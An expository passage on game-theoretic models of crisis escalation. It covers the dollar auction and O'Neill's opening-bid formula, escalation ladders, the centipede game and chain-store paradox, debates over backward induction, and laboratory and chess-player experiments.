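More force doesn't always mean more risk, though. In the model in Schram (2025), *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, the danger depends on how long the fighting lasts, and evenly matched armies fight longer. The defender chooses its forces, which give it a probability p of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to make a challenge, and the defender whether to fight. If they fight, the conflict turns nuclear at a rate n and ends conventionally at a rate α / (p(1 − p)), so the chance of a nuclear exchange is

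n / (n + α / (p(1 − p))).

If n is 0.1 and α is 0.25, this is about 9% when the sides are evenly matched and 3.5% when the defender has a 90% chance of winning. A state that fears escalation may therefore use overwhelming force to end the fighting quickly. Schram suggests this explains the Soviet repression of the Hungarian revolution in 1956, which he thinks Powell's emphasis on restraint can't account for.

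Nuclear risk also has two opposite effects on how large an army the defender needs to deter the challenger. It makes war less attractive to the challenger, so a smaller army may be enough. But it also makes the defender less willing to fight over the disputed asset, so the defender may need a larger army to make its threat credible.

Kenkel and Schram give a further reason why capabilities matter. Western governments armed Ukraine because the weapons helped it fight, not in the hope that Russia would find the danger too great and retreat. They accepted some risk of a wider war as a side effect. When the direct costs of such measures differ between types of state, the link between resolve and risk can reverse. In one of their examples, a defender can choose a measure with a 5% risk of war that secures 40% of the disputed asset, or one with a 20% risk that secures 75%. The more resolved type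 prefers the milder measure, which it can use at a cost of 0.1 instead of 0.45. Both measures have high costs for the less resolved type, which chooses the riskier one because it achieves more.

### Do leaders run such risks?

Many historians and political scientists doubt that governments behave like this. Powell discusses Richard Betts and Marc Trachtenberg, who took brinkmanship to mean that leaders are eager to run risks and found that real leaders were not. He replies that the theory doesn't require eagerness, because a state may hate raising the risk and still do it if it hates backing down more. He thinks both scholars' evidence fits this, including Trachtenberg's view that leaders consciously manipulated the risk during the Cuban missile crisis. The low bids in Powell's model support his reply.

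Reiter (2025) makes a more damaging objection in *Brinkmanship*, arguing that states don't deliberately create a risk of losing control because they want to keep the choice between war and peace for themselves. He finds that states have almost never escalated to war inadvertently since 1945, and that in the few cases where they did, no state had created the risk to make a commitment credible. He also finds no brinkmanship in the crises over Berlin, the Taiwan Strait and Cuba.

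The rarity of accidental wars is, by itself, weak evidence that crises are safe. If each crisis carried a 1.5% risk of disaster, as in Powell's illustration, 20 crises would pass without one about 74% of the time, and 200 would produce only about three disasters on average. Schelling similarly compared an uneventful crisis to surviving one round of Russian roulette, which doesn't show that the game is safe.

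Reiter's evidence about leaders' intentions is harder to answer. It counts against the idea that governments deliberately create a risk of war, but less against Schelling's other claim, that alerts and troop movements ordered for other reasons create this risk whether or not anyone intends it. That risk could still deter an opponent. In the three-step tree, a step is just as dangerous whether the player wants the risk or merely accepts it.

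The tree requires both sides to know the size of the risk, but Schelling thought that nobody on the slope could be sure of it. Pauly and McDermott, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, add that human emotions bring chance into bargaining in ways that rational calculations of cost and benefit don't anticipate. Even a modest error can change the solution. When disaster is worth −80 to both sides, the defender resists because the 20% risk at its step is below its limit of 22%, so the challenger makes no challenge. If both sides mistook that risk for 25%, the defender would submit, so the challenger would go ahead.

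## Long escalations: the dollar auction

The crises we have solved so far end after a few moves. Martin Shubik's *The Dollar Auction game* (1971) describes a contest that can go on much longer. An auctioneer offers a dollar bill to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay its bid and gets nothing.

Once two people have bid, neither wants to stop. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) describes a bidder, A, who has bid 95 cents when B bids $1. Stopping would cost A 95 cents, while winning with $1.05 would cost only 5 cents, so A raises. B then makes the same calculation, and the bidding passes the value of the prize. Shubik called this the "paradox of escalation". Each raise looks sensible because the earlier bids are lost whatever happens next, but together the bidders can end up paying far more than a dollar. The American troop build-up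 in Vietnam in the 1960s is a standard example of this pattern.

### Solving the auction backward

The auction has a solution if the bidding must stop somewhere. Suppose two bidders take turns, each has $3.00, and each bid must be a multiple of 10 cents and higher than the other's. They know each other's budgets, and a bidder who would do equally well by bidding or passing will pass.

Nobody can top $3.00, so a bid of $3.00 wins. A bidder who has bid $2.10 would raise to $3.00, because the extra 90 cents is less than the dollar prize, but a bidder who has bid only $2.00 would not, because the raise would cost the whole dollar. So whoever first bids $2.10 wins. The other bidder has bid at most $2.00 and would have to bid $3.00 to win, so they pass.

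Since $2.10 is now as good as $3.00, we can repeat the argument one stage earlier, and then again:

| A bidder who has already bid | would raise to | at an extra cost of | and so beats anyone who has bid at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.10 | $3.00 | $0.90 | $2.00 |
| $1.20 | $2.10 | $0.90 | $1.10 |
| $0.30 | $1.20 | $0.90 | $0.20 |

The first player therefore bids 30 cents. The second has bid nothing and would have to bid $1.20 to win a dollar, so it stays out, and the first player gains 70 cents. Opening with 20 cents would fail, because the second player could bid 30 cents and the first would then have to add a dollar to reach $1.20.

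Like the soft challenger's advance payment for mobilisation in the demand game, the 30 cents already spent make the threat to go on credible.

The result depends partly on the rule about passing when indifferent. In a smaller auction with a $2 prize, $3 budgets and $1 steps, the rule leads the first player to bid $1 and win. Without it, there are also subgame-perfect equilibria in which the first player bids $2 and gains nothing, or doesn't bid at all.

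### O'Neill's formula

The general solution comes from O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*. If we measure the budget and the prize in bidding steps, then

opening bid = (budget − 1) mod (prize − 1) + 1,

where "mod" means the remainder after division. In our example the budget is 30 steps and the prize is 10. Dividing 29 by 9 leaves 2, and adding 1 gives 3 steps, or 30 cents. The divisor is the prize minus one because that is the most a bidder will add to a bid in order to win. In O'Neill's own example, each player has $2.50 and bids in nickels, so the budget is 50 steps and the prize is 20. Dividing 49 by 19 leaves 11, so the opening bid is 12 nickels, or 60 cents.

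O'Neill concluded that the auction is "not innately a trap", unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, and that it exploits some irrationality in the bidders. Rational players would never bid against each other.

The size of the opening bid is much less stable than this conclusion. With a $1 prize and 10-cent steps, the formula gives:

| Budget of each player | Opening bid | First player's gain |
|---|---|---|
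| $2.70 | $0.90 | $0.10 |
| $2.80 | $0.10 | $0.90 |
| $2.90 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| $3.00 | $0.30 | $0.70 |
| $3.10 | $0.40 | $0.60 |

A player who thought that both budgets were $2.70 when they were really $2.80 would open with nine times the necessary amount. The opening bid also depends on the bid increment. With $3.00 budgets, it is 30 cents if the players bid in dimes, 15 cents if they bid in nickels and 3 cents if they bid in single cents. No government knows its rival's limits this precisely, so governments can't use the formula to decide how large a first commitment should be.

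### Large raises and unequal budgets

The solution also depends on the players' ability to jump, for instance from 30 cents to $1.20. Suppose instead that every bid had to be exactly 10 cents above the other player's. With $3.00 budgets, only the second player could bid $3.00, so it would always do better to answer than to drop out. The first player would lose any contest it started, so it wouldn't open. With $3.10 budgets, the first player would have the last possible bid, and it could win the dollar for 10 cents.

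Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky (2006), in *Jump Bidding and Budget Constraints in All-Pay Auctions and Wars of Attrition*, study players who have different budgets and value the prize differently. In their version, the second bidder only has to match the first bidder's bid. If jump bids are not allowed, the player with the larger budget wins, however little it values the prize, and pays at most one bid increment. If the budgets are equal, the second bidder wins and pays nothing. Changing the tie rule is therefore enough to reverse O'Neill's result about who wins.

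When players can jump, the winner is usually the player with the higher limit, where a player's limit is the smaller of its budget and its value for the prize. But the first bidder sometimes wins even when the second has the higher limit. In one example, the first bidder values the prize at 10.5 and has a budget of 20, while the second values it at 13.5 and has a budget of 15. The first can win by opening with 6. The second would never bid more than 13, and the first could answer 13 with 16, which is beyond the second's budget. The first would be willing to do this because it would add only 10 to its bid, less than the prize is worth to it. The second foresees this and stays out. If the second had moved first, it could have won by opening with 11.

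If neither player has a budget limit, players can jump, and their values differ by at least one step, the player that values the prize more wins at once, because it can always raise by more than the other would pay to stay in. Nobody makes a large jump in equilibrium, but if large jumps were impossible, there would also be equilibria in which the player with the lower value wins. Escalation dominance in the two-level game works similarly, since the defender concedes because of a possible escalation that never takes place.

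### What bidders do

In all of these solutions at most one person bids, and in O'Neill's the auctioneer collects 60 cents. In real auctions, Shubik wrote, total payments of three to five dollars for a one-dollar bill were not uncommon. He recommended holding the auction at a party with a large crowd, because people tend not to start calculating until at least two of them have bid, when it is too late to avoid escalation.

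A crowd at a party is a poor test of backward induction, since the bidders don't know each other's budgets and haven't thought about the game. But Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra (2019), in *The Dollar Auction Game*, found that laboratory players also rarely reached the equilibrium. Groups made better decisions than individuals on average, but individuals improved with practice and did nearly as well as groups by the final rounds. This suggests that much of the overbidding comes from not yet understanding the game. That is only mildly reassuring about governments, which decide in groups but seldom face the same crisis repeatedly.

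Some bidders may also care about more than money. Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues (2015), in *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, pair a player who follows O'Neill's strategy with one who also values the other's losses. With our $3.00 budgets, such a contest could go like this:

1. The first player bids 30 cents, and the spiteful one bids 40 cents instead of passing.
2. The first player raises to $1.20, as the solution recommends, and the spiteful one bids $1.30.
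3. The first player raises to $2.10, and the spiteful one bids $3.00.

The first player loses $2.10. The spiteful player wins the dollar but still loses $2.00, and the auctioneer collects $5.10. If the spiteful player had passed at the start, it would have lost nothing, but the first player would have gained 70 cents. The spiteful player prefers to fight if it puts more than about 42% of the weight on the other player's loss and the rest on its own gain.

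Waniek and colleagues find that when budgets are equal, a strongly spiteful player can almost always win the prize while forcing its opponent to spend most of its budget. A purely malicious player, who cares only about the other's loss, can do more damage with the smaller budget than with the larger one. The victim in these examples never revises its opinion of its opponent, even after seeing a bid that no player who wanted only the money would make.

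### Escalation between rational players

Escalation can happen without mistakes or spite if the players don't know how much the prize is worth to each other. Dekel and colleagues describe an equilibrium for this case with no budget limits. Suppose each player's value is equally likely to be anything between zero and $1, and only that player knows it. The first player opens with half the square of its value, so a player who values the prize at 80 cents bids 0.8² / 2 = 32 cents. The second player can work out the 80 cents from this bid. If it values the prize at less, it passes. If it values the prize at more, it bids 80 cents, and the first player gives up and loses its 32 cents.

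Both players pay in this second case, though the contest stops after two bids. Waniek and colleagues report a stronger result by the economist Gabrielle Demange, who showed in 1992 that the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation when players are unsure of each other's strength.

Long contests are also possible when the players are fully informed. Leininger (1989), in *Escalation and Cooperation in Conflict Situations*, confirmed O'Neill's conclusion for bids in fixed steps but found equilibria with escalating bids in a more general model. In these equilibria, the players first stand firm and later become conciliatory, and the contest ends in what he calls a "draw", with both committed to the same level. According to Waniek and colleagues, the players randomize.

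*Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2022) gives a simple equilibrium in which two rivals with no budget limits randomize between raising and stopping. Each raise increases the price by one step, δ, and the player who is behind raises with probability 1 − 2δ/v, where v is the prize. With 10-cent steps and a $1 prize, that probability is 0.8. A raise costs 20 cents, because it moves the player from one step behind to one step ahead. The rival then gives up with probability 0.2, so the expected return is 0.2 × $1 = 20 cents. The player behind is therefore indifferent between raising and stopping, and willing to randomize.

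If bidding starts from 10 and 20 cents, the auctioneer collects $1.10 on average, slightly more than the prize, even though neither player miscalculates at any point. The total exceeds a dollar about 41% of the time, and the winning bid alone does about 13% of the time.

In a dollar auction with three bidders, Ødegaard and Zheng find equilibria in which the player in third place keeps trying to leap to the front until it has fallen too far behind. Just before that point, the player in second place stops raising to give the third a chance to catch up. Once two players have taken the lead, all three expect to do better than they would if the third dropped out for good.

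### An auction with no last step

O'Neill could solve the auction by backward induction because the players' limited budgets meant it had to end. In *On the Rationality of Escalation*, Lescanne and Perrinel (2018) argue that this assumption removes what the game was meant to capture. Their auction has fixed raises and no budget limits. They find two kinds of subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which one player always continues and the other always stops. Continuing wins the prize against a player who always stops, but every raise is wasted against one who always continues.

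Both players stopping at every turn is not an equilibrium, because either could then win with one more bid. Lescanne and Perrinel at first believed it was, and changed their minds only when they failed to prove it with Coq, a program for checking proofs.

They conclude that a player in the middle of the auction can rationally stop, expecting the other to continue, or rationally continue, expecting the other to stop. If both continue, they escalate. The weak point of this explanation is that the players must be acting on different equilibria, so at least one has the wrong expectation. If the auction is still going after a player has raised ten times, expecting the other to stop each time, that player has been wrong ten times.

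Lescanne (2013), in *A simple case of rationality of escalation*, acknowledges this criticism and offers a game that avoids it. Two players take turns choosing to stop or continue, with no last turn. Whoever stops gets 0 and the other gets 1. There is an equilibrium in which one player always continues and the other continues any number of times before stopping. So however long one player continues, the other cannot conclude that it will never stop, and both can continue for ever without learning that they are wrong to expect the other to stop.

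This works because players lose nothing by continuing in that game. In an auction with 10-cent steps, each raise costs a player 20 cents, so continuing pays off only if the rival stops within the player's next four raises. Believing that the rival will eventually give up isn't enough to justify another raise. Lescanne's argument therefore fits a standoff that takes few resources to maintain, such as a diplomatic boycott, better than one that uses up armies.

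He has a stronger case against solving a short version of an endless game and assuming that the answer carries over. In O'Neill's formula, the opening bid keeps cycling between 10 and 90 cents as the budgets grow, so it never settles on a value that we could assign to the auction without budget limits. Real governments do have limits, but if neither side knows what they are, backward induction has no last move to start from.

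### An escalation ladder without payoffs

O'Neill's solution counts back from a fixed limit in equal stages. *Impartial Combinatorial Games and the Nuclear Escalation Ladder* (June 2026) applies a similar count to crises without using payoffs. As in the earlier four-rung example, the two sides must take turns climbing, and the side that reaches the top rung, which represents nuclear use, loses.

Suppose a side can climb at most m rungs at a time. With one rung left, the side to move has to cross the threshold and loses. It also loses with m + 2 rungs left, because if it climbs d rungs, the other side can climb m + 1 − d and leave one. The same reply from 2m + 3 rungs leaves m + 2, and so on. In general, the side to move loses when the number of rungs left is one more than a multiple of m + 1, and from any other position it can win by leaving the other side such a number.

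On a ladder of 10 rungs with jumps of one or two, for example, the first side to leave the bottom loses, because 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. With an eleventh rung the first side wins, because it can climb one and leave the other with 10. The paper applies this result to the dispute between massive retaliation and flexible response, arguing that extra intermediate options may stabilise or destabilise the status quo, depending on a remainder that is easy to overlook. The opening bid in the dollar auction varies irregularly for a similar reason, but there the size of each stage depends on the value of the prize rather than on an assumption about doctrine.

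The paper justifies requiring governments to climb by arguing that backing down is politically damaging once a crisis has begun. That may be reasonable halfway up the ladder, but the rule is strange on the bottom rung, where there is no crisis yet and most governments stay for years.

It also extends the count to several theatres at once. Each turn, a side escalates in one theatre of its choice, and the side that crosses the last remaining threshold loses. Suppose Europe and the Pacific are both one rung from nuclear use. The side to move wins by crossing the threshold in one of them, since its opponent then has to cross the other. So the rule rewards the first use of nuclear weapons, even though the paper's reason for the rule is that no side wants to fire first.

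The paper presents its results as structural and makes no claim to predict behaviour. It lists several limits:

- If the permitted jumps have gaps, such as one or three rungs but not two, the simple rule no longer holds.
- Without payoffs, the model can't represent how much each side cares about what is at stake.
- The theory for several theatres is incomplete.
- Letting a side climb down would allow the game to go on for ever, and the paper leaves this case, the most realistic one, to future work.
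- With three powers there is no comparable rule at all.

### How far the auction resembles a war

O'Neill thought the auction resembled international escalation because governments in a conflict commit resources that they won't get back. The auction also captures the position of the side that is behind, which can reasonably consider only what more it would have to commit at the next step and what it might win. In Powell's auction of risk, by contrast, both sides bear only the lower bid.

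The auction leaves out bargaining. O'Neill's analysis excludes collusion and threats, and a dollar bill can't be divided. If two bidders could make a binding agreement, one would bid 10 cents and they would share the remaining 90. States in a crisis can talk throughout and can often split what they are fighting over, so a model of a long war also has to explain why they didn't settle earlier.

The dollar auction also has no status quo to defend. Someone who stays out of the auction loses nothing, whereas a defender that stays out of a crisis gives up something it already holds. And since the highest bid always wins, a bid affects the other side only by outbidding it. In a war, the resources each side commits change the probability of victory and destroy some of the other side's remaining resources.

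Arms races fit the auction better in one respect, because two states can build weapons for years without hurting each other. But the state that loses the race keeps its smaller arsenal, which can still deter an attack. In the auction, this would be like refunding part of the loser's bid, which makes it cheaper to stop.

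## Whether players reason backward

Backward induction is hard when the tree is long. In the dollar auction with $3.00 budgets, a 30-cent opening bid wins only if the other bidder can reason back from $3.00 through $2.10 and $1.20. Morone and colleagues found that laboratory bidders rarely did. Game theorists also disagree about whether fully rational players would have to reason this way.

### The centipede game

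Much of the argument concerns a game that the economist Robert Rosenthal published in 1981. Two players, Ann and Bob, take turns to stop or continue. Continuing costs the player who does it 1 but gives the other player 2 or 3. Apt and Simon use a version with six moves, and the table shows how to solve it from the bottom row up:

| Move | Player | Payoffs if the player stops (Ann, Bob) | What the player gets by continuing |
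|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Bob | 0, 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Ann | 3, 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Bob | 2, 4 | 3 |
| 5 | Ann | 5, 3 | 4 |
| 6 | Bob | 4, 6 | 5 |

If Bob continues at move 6, the game ends with 6 for Ann and 5 for him, so he stops and takes 6. Ann foresees this at move 5 and stops, since stopping gives her 5 and continuing would give her 4. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so Ann stops at move 1, with 1 for her and 0 for Bob. Both players would prefer any ending from move 3 onward.

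Ann stops at move 1 in every Nash equilibrium of the centipede game, so this result does not require subgame perfection. In the demand game, we needed subgame perfection to reject equilibria that depended on empty threats. The name "centipede" comes from the economist Ken Binmore, who drew a version with 100 moves.

The game could represent two armies withdrawing from a disputed border in stages. Each withdrawal slightly weakens the side that makes it but helps the other side by a larger amount, and either side can stop the process while it is ahead. If both governments know which stage is the last, backward induction predicts that neither army will move.

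### The chain-store paradox

In 1978, Selten found a related problem, using an example about deterrence. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop, knowing what happened in the earlier towns. If the competitor stays out, the store earns 5 in that town and the competitor gets 1 from using its money elsewhere. If the competitor enters, the store can accommodate it, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

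In the twentieth town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it accommodates. The competitor there will therefore enter whatever the store did before, which makes a price war in the nineteenth town pointless. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. All 20 competitors enter, and the store earns 20 × 2 = 40.

Selten called this the induction theory. He contrasted it with a deterrence theory, in which the store fights early entrants and accommodates only in the last few towns. If the threat of a price war keeps competitors out of the first 17 towns, the store earns 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if it had to fight ten price wars before the next seven competitors stayed out, it would earn 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41. Selten considered the induction theory logically correct but wrote that he would follow the deterrence theory himself if he played the store.

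A great power with many small potential challengers is in a similar position. According to the induction theory, it should give way in every dispute where fighting would be worse for it than conceding, because it can't build a reputation for resisting.

In 1982, the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed that a small doubt about the store's preferences is enough to make deterrence work. With Selten's payoffs, a competitor in the last town stays out if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the store likes price wars. With two towns left, 25% is enough, because a store that dislikes price wars will sometimes fight one to hide this. Each additional town halves the figure, and with ten towns left it is 1 in 1,024. Backward induction's prediction therefore holds when the store's preferences are known for certain, but it can be badly wrong when they are almost certain.

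### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1995) proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* that if the players' rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, they reach the backward-induction outcome. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The theorem covers finite games without the kind of ties that create several solutions.

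Aumann uses a weak definition of rationality, under which a player is irrational at a decision point only if it knows of another strategy that would have given it a higher payoff from there on. But his theorem requires players to be rational at all their decision points, including those they know play will never reach. Aumann calls this substantive rationality.

In the six-move game, Bob would stop at move 6 if he is rational. If Ann is rational and knows this, she would stop at move 5, because continuing would give her 4 instead of 5. For Bob to stop at move 4, he has to know that Ann is rational and that she knows he is. Each earlier move adds another layer of knowledge about what the other player knows, so Ann's decision to stop at move 1 depends on five layers. In a 100-move game, it would depend on 99.

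A weaker condition, material rationality, requires players to choose rationally only at the points they actually reach. It isn't enough in general, as the demand game shows. Suppose the soft challenger makes its demand and plans to attack if resisted, and the defender knows this and gives way. The defender has chosen well, because each side would lose 12 in a war with the soft challenger, and the defender loses only 10 by conceding. The challenger gets 10, its best payoff. It never has to carry out its foolish plan to attack, so neither player has done anything irrational at a point it reached, and only substantive rationality rules out the empty threat.

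*On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) shows that the first player in the centipede game, Ann, will stop immediately if it is common knowledge at the start that both players will choose rationally wherever they actually have to choose. Suppose the latest move that play could reach under this assumption were move 5. Bob would know at move 4 that Ann would stop at move 5, so by continuing he would knowingly get 3 instead of 4. He would therefore stop, and play could not reach move 5. The same argument rules out every move after the first. Aumann wrote out a long formal proof of this simple idea because, he said, he had made mistakes in this area more than once.

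### What an unexpected move tells the other player

Many game theorists think the backward argument undermines itself. Ann stops at move 1 because of what Bob would do at move 2. But if Bob has to move, Ann has already contradicted the theory by not stopping, so it is unclear why he should still assume that she will stop at move 3.

Bob gets 2 if he stops at move 2. If he continues, he gets 1 if Ann stops at move 3, and can get 4 by stopping at move 4 if she doesn't. He should therefore continue if he thinks there is a better than one-in-three chance that she will continue, since at exactly one in three his expected payoff from continuing is 1 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 = 2, the same as from stopping. Ann can foresee this, so she may have a good reason to continue at move 1.

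Binmore raised this objection in 1987 and believes most theorists now accept that rational players might abandon their backward-induction strategies after a deviation. Philip Reny similarly argued that even if both players start out believing in each other's rationality, Ann's decision to continue must end that shared belief, so continuing can be rational. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) summarise his argument in *Checkmate*.

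Aumann rejects the argument. His assumption concerns what the players know at the start of the game, and it already includes how each would choose at every later point. Under that assumption Ann doesn't continue, so Bob never receives the surprising evidence. Aumann also notes that his 1998 proof for the centipede game avoids the issue, since it doesn't involve what players would do at points they don't reach.

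The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, however, proved that common knowledge of substantive rationality does not imply backward induction. Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, traces the contradiction between Aumann's and Stalnaker's results to the meaning of "if a player were to reach this point, it would choose rationally". Aumann keeps the player's beliefs about the others' strategies fixed in this hypothetical, while Stalnaker lets the player revise them.

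The difference matters even when the players' interests coincide. Suppose Ann can stop at once, which gives each player 2. If she continues, Bob can stop, which gives each 1. If he continues too, Ann chooses whether each gets 0 or 3. Backward induction gives each player 3. But suppose Bob would take Ann's continuing as a sign that she is confused and might choose 0 at the end. He would then stop. Ann knows this, so she stops first, and each gets 2. Ann is not confused, and Bob doesn't think she is, because she never makes the move that would change his mind. On Stalnaker's reading, both are substantively rational. On Aumann's, Bob would still believe Ann was rational if she continued, so he would have to continue too.

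Two governments that both want a settlement could each hold back a generous opening offer because the other would interpret it as erratic behaviour.

So the disagreement is partly about the word "know". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes hard information, which is always true and cannot be revised, from soft beliefs, which may be wrong and can change. Aumann's players have hard information about each other, whereas Stalnaker's can change their minds. In *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), Binmore himself accepts that Aumann's claim can be justified if we reinterpret knowledge suitably.

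Other theorists have tried to identify which part of the assumption backward induction needs. In *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, Balkenborg and Winter (1994) found that, for a class of these games, the minimal condition is that each player knows the players will be rational at later decision points. Players need not know that they were rational at earlier ones. A player who sees a blunder can therefore still reason backward if it is sure there won't be another. Selten's stricter equilibrium concept of 1975 has a similar effect, because it treats every departure from the plan as an isolated slip.

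*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) uses a concept called Historical Equilibrium. Players still work out the value of later play backward, but they also treat each observed move as evidence about the other player's whole plan, and they choose their own plans knowing that others will do the same. This seems closer to how governments interpret each other, but it is harder to apply than backward induction, which lets us ignore everything that happened before the decision we are solving.

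### A challenge that should not have come

In the demand game with the soft challenger, the challenger makes no demand and the defender plans to resist if it does. Suppose a demand arrives anyway. The defender's plan assumed that the challenger would back down, and it now has to decide whether that is still true. The answer depends on why the demand came:

| Why the challenger made the demand | What it does if resisted | Defender's best reply |
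|---|---|---|
| An official acted without permission | Backs down | Resist |
| It wrongly expected the defender to give way | Backs down | Resist |
| It did not think about the defender's reply | Backs down | Resist |
| It is hard, and the defender misjudged its payoffs | Attacks | Give way |

A challenger that failed to look ahead will still back down, because at its last decision it only has to see that −10 is better than −12. The defender should therefore worry less about whether the challenger reasons backward than about getting the challenger's payoffs wrong.

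In the original table, resisting is worth 10 to the defender against a soft challenger and −15 against a hard one, and giving way is worth −10. If h is the probability, after a demand, that the challenger is hard, the defender should resist as long as 10(1 − h) − 15h is more than −10, that is, when h is below 80%.

Suppose the defender initially thinks there is a 5% chance that the challenger is hard. A hard challenger would certainly make a demand, and a soft one would do so by accident 1% of the time. After a demand, the probability that the challenger is hard is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 84%, so the defender should give way. If accidents happen 2% of the time, the probability is only about 72%, and the defender should resist.

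A plan to resist that was right before the demand can therefore be wrong after it, and no government can estimate probabilities precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%. A soft challenger that understood this would also have a reason to make the demand on purpose, which would make demands weaker evidence of hardness. If the defender had been certain that the challenger was soft, Bayes' rule would give no answer, because it doesn't apply to an event that had been assigned zero probability.

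Backward induction assumes that the payoffs are right and that any unexpected move is a mistake. That assumption is reasonable for solving a tree, but a government that has just been surprised should not rely on it, because it may have misjudged its opponent's payoffs.

### Students and the centipede

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had people play the game for money. Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994) describes the design. In the four-move version, two pots started at 40 cents and 10 cents, and both doubled each time a player passed. Whoever took the money got the larger pot. The first player got 40 cents by taking at once, but if both players always passed, the first got $6.40 and the second $1.60.

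The subjects were students at the California Institute of Technology and Pasadena City College. They played through computers and never met the same opponent twice, so they couldn't build a reputation. According to EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, only 7% of the four-move games ended at the first move, compared with 1% in a six-move version and 15% when the stakes were higher. Of 138 subjects, only one took the money at every opportunity, while nine always passed, even at the last move. One player earned $75 in under an hour, whereas a player who always followed the theory would have earned about $7.

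McKelvey and Palfrey suggest that selfish players might pass if they believe that a few opponents are altruists who always pass. A selfish player can then gain by imitating an altruist for a while and taking the money later, much as the store in Kreps and Wilson's model fights early price wars. This fits the finding that players were more likely to take as the pot grew.

Altruism does not explain the results of a follow-up experiment in which the total was fixed. The two pots started out equal, and each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger one. Passing had no benefit for the pair, so even an altruist who liked equality should have taken a pot on the first move, but more than half of the games continued past it. The games still ended early, and the researchers turned to a statistical model in which players make mistakes and know that others do too.

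The subjects also learned, and later games in a session tended to end sooner. Cox and James (2015) repeated the experiment over ten rounds in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* and again saw play unravel towards the equilibrium.

### Chess players

If students continue because they lack skill at looking ahead, experts at it should stop. In *Field centipedes*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009) tested highly ranked chess players in a six-move game. Stopping at the first move gave $4 to the first player and $1 to the second, and the amounts doubled with each pass, up to $256 and $64. Of the chess players, 69% stopped at the first move, including every grandmaster. *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020), a teaching exercise based on the experiment, puts the share of students who did so at 7.5%.

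In a laboratory experiment, students played against chess players, and the outcome moved towards the equilibrium. The students were no better at reasoning than before, so their expectations about the opponent must have changed.

Levitt and colleagues then ran the same six-move game at two American chess tournaments in 2008 and got almost the opposite result. Their 206 players included 26 grandmasters. The two players in each pair sat in separate rooms, exchanged moves by instant message and played the game once.

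| Experiment | Players | First player's payoff from stopping at once | Games that ended at the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKelvey and Palfrey, four moves | Students | $0.40 | 7% |
| McKelvey and Palfrey, six moves | Students | $0.40 | 1% |
| Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Chess players | $4 | 69% |
| Palacios-Huerta and Volij | Grandmasters | $4 | 100% |
| Levitt and colleagues | Chess players | $4 | 3.9% |
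| Levitt and colleagues | Grandmasters | $4 | 0% |

Only 16 grandmasters in the later experiment moved first, but the gap between 26 of 26 and none of 16 is too large to be chance. Nearly 45% of the games reached at least the fifth move, and 37% of the players who reached the sixth passed there, although passing was certain to cost them $64.

First players who passed at move 1 earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they would have got by stopping. Passing is worthwhile on average for a first player who thinks there is a better than one-in-seven chance that the other will pass too, since 2 × 6/7 + 16 × 1/7 = 4. Aumann notes that his theorem requires absolute certainty about rationality, and that even a belief held with probability 1 is not enough. People who pass therefore show that this assumption doesn't describe them, which doesn't refute the theorem.

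Levitt and colleagues think cooperation among tournament players may explain their result. Chess players often agree to draws late in a tournament, and some agree in advance to split the prize money. One grandmaster, guessing that his opponent was another chess player, said "this man is my friend. I can trust him" and went on to the last move. Such cooperation can't explain why the chess players in Palacios-Huerta and Volij's experiment behaved so differently. The conflict between the two experiments remains unresolved.

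### A purer test

Levitt and colleagues also gave the same players a game in which trust is irrelevant. In Race to 100, two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches exactly 100 wins $10. Players can solve the game by counting back from 100 in equal steps, as on the escalation ladder without payoffs. The second player can always win by bringing the total to 10, 20, 30 and so on.

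In 57% of pairs, a player solved this game at the first key number. In a variant with numbers from 1 to 10, the first player can win by choosing 1 and then reaching 12, 23, 34 and so on. Only 12.6% of first players opened with 1, and in nearly two-thirds of the games neither player found the solution until the total reached 78 or more. Most of these experts could reason back a few steps from the end, but they didn't reason all the way back to the start unless the answer formed an obvious pattern.

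Fifteen players made no mistakes in either version of the race. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped at once. Across the whole game, the 15 stopped at only 17% of their opportunities, about the same rate as the players who showed no skill in the race. So continuing in a centipede game is poor evidence that someone can't reason backward. By the same logic, when a government makes a demand that backward induction rules out, we can't conclude that it failed to think ahead.

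### What players look at

In *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) watched how people gathered information before choosing in a bargaining game. The sum to be divided shrank from $5.00 to $2.50 to $1.25 over three rounds. One player proposed a division, and the other could refuse and make the next proposal. If the third proposal failed, both got nothing. By backward induction, the last proposer keeps the whole $1.25, so the second-round proposer has to offer $1.25 and keeps the other $1.25. The first player should therefore offer $1.25 of the $5.00.

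The average offer was $2.11, much closer to an equal split. A computer display hid the sums and recorded which ones players looked at, in what order and for how long. Players who reasoned backward would have needed to study the last round first, but most players concentrated on the current round and didn't look far ahead.

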